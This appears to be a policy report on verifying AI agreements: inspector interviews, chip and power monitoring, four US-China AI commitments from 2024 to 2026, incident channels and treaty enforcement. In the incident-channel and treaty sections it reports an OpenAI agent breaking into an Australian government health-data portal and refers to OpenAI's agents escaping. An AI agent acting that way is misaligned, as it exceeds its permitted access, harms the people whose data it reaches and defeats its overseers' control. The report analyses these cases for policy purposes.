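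The operator might send impostors to the interviews or leave the people who know most off the list. Inspectors could compare the list with scientific publications and social media, and ask questions only a real specialist could answer. Impostors would also meet a foreign inspector in private, where they could say who had sent them.

Their other proposals include cash rewards and asylum. Rewards should depend on independent confirmation, since otherwise people would have a reason to invent violations. Asylum would have to cover the family too, as the fate of the Iraqi engineer's relatives showed.

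Interviews need less courage from staff, because people can reveal things without meaning to. If three engineers describe the same month's work differently, the inspector knows where to look next. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

Interviews on neutral ground have a precedent of sorts. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private, and to take them and their families abroad for interviews. Hans Blix, who led the UN's search for chemical and biological weapons, reported the following March that inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. He said it was hard to rule out undue influence inside Iraq and that he intended to ask for interviews abroad,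 but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

Iraq was under threat of war when it accepted those terms. China would have to agree to something similar voluntarily, and probably change its laws. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, which could easily include the records of an advanced model. Its new protection for doctors who report outbreaks would not help an engineer who talks to foreigners.

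A state might reasonably worry that inspectors would use private interviews to steal trade secrets. The two sides could agree on the questions in advance, and employees could tell their company afterwards if an inspector went beyond them. Citizens of other countries could conduct the interviews. These safeguards would reassure an honest company, but any limit on what staff can say also makes it easier for a dishonest company to hide violations.

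#### Spies, and fewer witnesses

National intelligence is the only human layer of verification that needs no permission from the inspected state, but it is also the hardest for other countries to check. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller states could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has a strong interest in catching the other's violations.

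That interest doesn't guarantee that anyone else will hear about it. For example, Britain and the United States privately raised Vladimir Pasechnik's account of the Soviet weapons programme with Moscow.

All the checks that rely on people may weaken as AI takes over more of the work of building AI, because fewer people will know what a company is doing. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training the AIs doing this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The operator could train that behaviour out, but it would need people to do so, and any of them might reveal it.

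### What still needs testing

When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, no published study had measured how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. By the end of November, researchers had measured these false alarms in several ways, but their experiments still differ greatly from what an inspector would face.

Kimpson monitored one chip running a tiny model, and Rahman and Tajdari monitored up to eight chips at a time. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, and a company that serves many models to millions of users would have to record far more kinds of normal work than the three Kimpson recorded.

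The chips in all three experiments came from Nvidia. A Chinese data centre might use Huawei's, and results from one chip don't always carry over to another. Rahman and Tajdari found that detectors trained on one type of data-centre chip usually worked well on another, with over 90% accuracy. Detectors trained on home-computer chips often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, which is worse than guessing. The experiments also didn't involve a manufacturer that wanted the monitoring to fail.

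No one has run a pilot of the taps and sensors in a working commercial data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with prototypes and pilots, then inviting the best security experts to attack them, and only then manufacturing in quantity. Funding has been small for a job of this size. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for related work.

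The chips may take the longest. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms that Ansari assessed, the ones most needed for checking compliance with a treaty were the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of them were in use. If work started now, that would be 2032 at the earliest. The plan also depends on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari expects production to become less concentrated over time.

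Inspectors could do some things much sooner. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre, install cameras to check that none leave, and look at the wiring. All of this requires the state to give them ongoing access.

Governments could also use these tools on their own companies, which is technically easier because a company is a weaker opponent than a state. If Beijing wanted to know whether a Chinese developer had declared all its large training runs, it could order the company to accept a probe and send technicians to guard the probe, without having to persuade a rival power. But the technicians would need protection from local officials, as the people who run the air monitors do. Foreign governments would not see the readings unless Beijing chose to share them.

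None of this early work needs a treaty. Cankaya and colleagues think that one AI server, one prototype of their device and one server to check the results would be enough for a first demonstration.

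## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and whether it can be checked

These monitoring tools could be most useful to inspectors in an agreement between the United States and China. Between November 2024 and November 2026, the two governments made four public commitments on AI. All four are short, and neither government has published a way to check any of them.

### Four commitments in two years

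Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first commitment in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither side's promise depended on the other's. Each side thought the policy sensible anyway, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

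At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the trade talks with China, said the aim was "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began about four months later, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

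During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two sides agreed to set up what the White House called "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical, though the Chinese one uses "AI". Washington kept chip export controls out of its proposal for the channel, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

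The fourth commitment followed a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Its wording comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he described the promise as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that chose and attacked its own target would break the first version, but might satisfy the second if a general had approved the wider operation.

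### The November talks

In September the two governments also scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 24 November Gilad Abiri still described it in Caixin as set for that month, and neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The November round was supposed to settle how the incident channel would work. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides still had to define a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes'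 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that as far as he knew the U.S.-China AI incident channel was already running. But on 10 November Bessent still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

### What a breach would look like

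| Commitment | Example of a breach | Who could see it | Published check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Software that can order a launch by itself | A few officers and engineers, and perhaps foreign spies | None |
| AI dialogue (May 2026) | One side stops attending | The other side | None needed |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | A government hides a serious incident | The company, its government and any victims who notice | None |
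| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | A weapon attacks without human approval | Its operators; the enemy sees the attack but not who ordered it | None |

The promise that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons is the hardest to check, but it may need checking least, because no leader has much reason to give that decision to software. The promise still allows AI to influence the decision. If a system warned a president that missiles were ten minutes away and recommended a launch, the promise would be kept as long as a human decided.

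A recent American case shows how weak that protection can be. Chinese state television cited a CNN report that a chatbot had led US military analysts to mistake a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when officers rechecked the intelligence and found that AI had helped produce it. Humans were involved throughout, so boarding the ship would not have broken the promise that Trump and Xi later made in Shenzhen.

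A government can use the incident channel only if its own companies tell it what happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal. OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September, according to the same broadcast. The US government could hardly have warned anyone before August. The Chinese government has a similar problem, because its reporting rules seem to cover only incidents inside China.

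Governments have the strongest reason to use the channel when the other side will notice the incident anyway. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose views AI Safety in China summarised, warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A quick message could prevent that mistake. But a government could also use the channel to pass off a real attack as an accident, and the victim would need evidence from the attacker's computers to tell the difference.

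### Modest exchange or pressure first

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay narrow. Technical experts from both governments would compare how they test models for cyberattacks, weapons misuse and failures that could damage critical infrastructure, and how they reduce those risks. Neither side would adopt a measure in return for a concession, so there would be no bargain to verify. Export controls, China's open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

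Even talks like these could be useful to Washington. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials expected them to give insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That gives Beijing a reason to send people who know little about either.

The modest approach works for risks that each country would reduce on its own, but it does much less where restraint requires a sacrifice. If the United States won't delay a powerful model unless China delays one too, comparing test methods will not persuade either to wait.

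Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, would combine narrow talks with much heavier pressure. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he argues that Beijing wants talks mainly to obtain American technology. China then seemed about eight months behind the United States, and he argues that it would reject limits that kept it behind while it could still hope to catch up. He also considers any agreement impossible to verify. In his view, tighter chip controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, which would give Beijing more reason to want limits on American AI.

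McGuire's main evidence is the only earlier round of official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same mismatch. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the talks as staffed by generalists and national security personnel, and notes that neither government used an institution that could evaluate advanced models. The talks may therefore reflect poor preparation on both sides as much as Chinese bad faith.

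There is also a gap in McGuire's argument that Beijing would obey an agreement made under pressure because it would fear detection by superior American models. Those models can't inspect a sealed Chinese data centre. They could help analysts interpret satellite images or stolen documents, but the analysts would still have to get them.

The American lead has also shrunk since McGuire wrote. In August, CAISI, the US government's testing body, estimated that China's GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. McGuire could reply that the controls still had loopholes, and Washington has since moved to close some of them. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those rented in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne.

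### The case for a treaty, and views from China

Supporters of a verified treaty think that neither technical exchange nor an American lead would protect anyone from a model its developer could not control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose capping training runs and counting chips. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year halt to the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in an interview with Chinese state television that such cooperation is possible because no country wants AI to take over. He compared it to the United States and the Soviet Union working together to prevent a nuclear war that neither wanted.

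Hinton's comparison depends on both governments taking that danger seriously. McGuire notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a limited nuclear test ban only in 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that China's leaders have had no similar scare. The escape of OpenAI's agents may have been a small one.

The Chinese experts whom AI Safety in China surveyed around the May summit mostly want something between technical exchange and a treaty:

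- Xiao Qian calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposes exchanges on safety testing, crisis exercises and a channel for incidents.
- Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would bring Britain, France and Russia into the nuclear promise. A total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, in Sun's view, so the two countries should agree on detailed red lines.
- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts the mutual exchange of incident reports and test methods, but not Chinese companies "being folded passively" into reviews that Washington defines.
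- Authors at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, warn that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. They think only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective framework.

Cai's condition would matter in any negotiation over inspections, although these views are not government policy. A treaty would probably need testers from both countries, or from third countries, following rules that both sides had written.

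The governments also disagree about where to make rules. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump rejected global AI regulation at the Shenzhen summit, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

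### Treaties that assume independent regulators

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with enough independence from politicians to stop training runs, cancel licences and break up companies. China has no such regulators and is unlikely to create them. According to Asia Society, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's huge share sale days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. If regulators act on political leaders' wishes, they will probably also hold back from enforcing rules when those leaders want them to.

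A treaty could try to work with this system in three ways. The first is to require each country to give enforcement to a central body instead of local offices. The environmental inspection teams are evidence for this approach, since they could overrule a city's leaders. But authority over AI in China is also divided at the top. Asia Society found no Chinese agency that specialises in evaluating advanced models and has authority over the ministries involved.

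The treaty could also offer equipment, training and standard procedures to local offices. A clause that called China's local officials untrustworthy would insult the country, but it might accept technical help. Foreign trainers would then see how the offices worked, and standard record-keeping would make unusual entries easier to spot.

The third proposal would use the Party committees already inside many Chinese technology firms. Their members work on site and might hear that a team had skipped a test. But a private firm's committee usually answers to the Party organisation of its district or city, which may want the firm to succeed. The committee would need a separate way to report to Beijing, like the one the air monitors were given.

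All three changes would help Beijing control its companies, but they would not help other countries if Beijing itself decided to cheat. A more obedient chain of command would make a secret project easier to run. An independent regulator is valuable to other countries because it can contradict its own government, and without one, foreign inspectors would have to do that.

The United States does not meet the requirement either. CAISI has no power over releases, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. In April 2026, according to Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Under an executive order from June, companies may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order's tests are classified, so Beijing could not see what standard an American model had met.

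### Why Beijing might doubt Washington

American commitments can end with a presidency. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration, according to Asia Society. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. It gave proper notice, so it did not breach the treaty, but a country that had relied on it still lost its protection.

A China Daily editorial from November 2026 accused Washington of promoting AI cooperation while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. As American AI companies work more closely with US security agencies, Beijing has more reason to suspect that a joint safety test would also serve American intelligence.

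China can learn about American AI companies from newspapers, court filings and letters from Congress, which revealed a good deal about OpenAI's failures in 2026. The United States gets much less information of this kind from China. But the promises on nuclear and other weapons concern secret military systems, which each government has to monitor mainly through its spies.

The less a country trusts its rival, the more likely inspections must be to catch cheating. Suppose a country assigns a value of 10 to racing secretly while its rival holds back, 6 to both holding back, 2 to both racing openly, and 0 to holding back while its rival races secretly. If inspectors catch the country cheating, both sides race openly. When the country fully trusts its rival, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance of being caught cheating is above 50%.

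| Chance that the rival will cheat | Chance of being caught needed to make restraint pay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 58% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 67% or more | No chance is high enough |

The values are invented, but other values give the same result. The more each government expects the other to cheat or withdraw, the better the inspections have to be. Beyond some point, even perfect inspection of its own conduct will not persuade a government to hold back.
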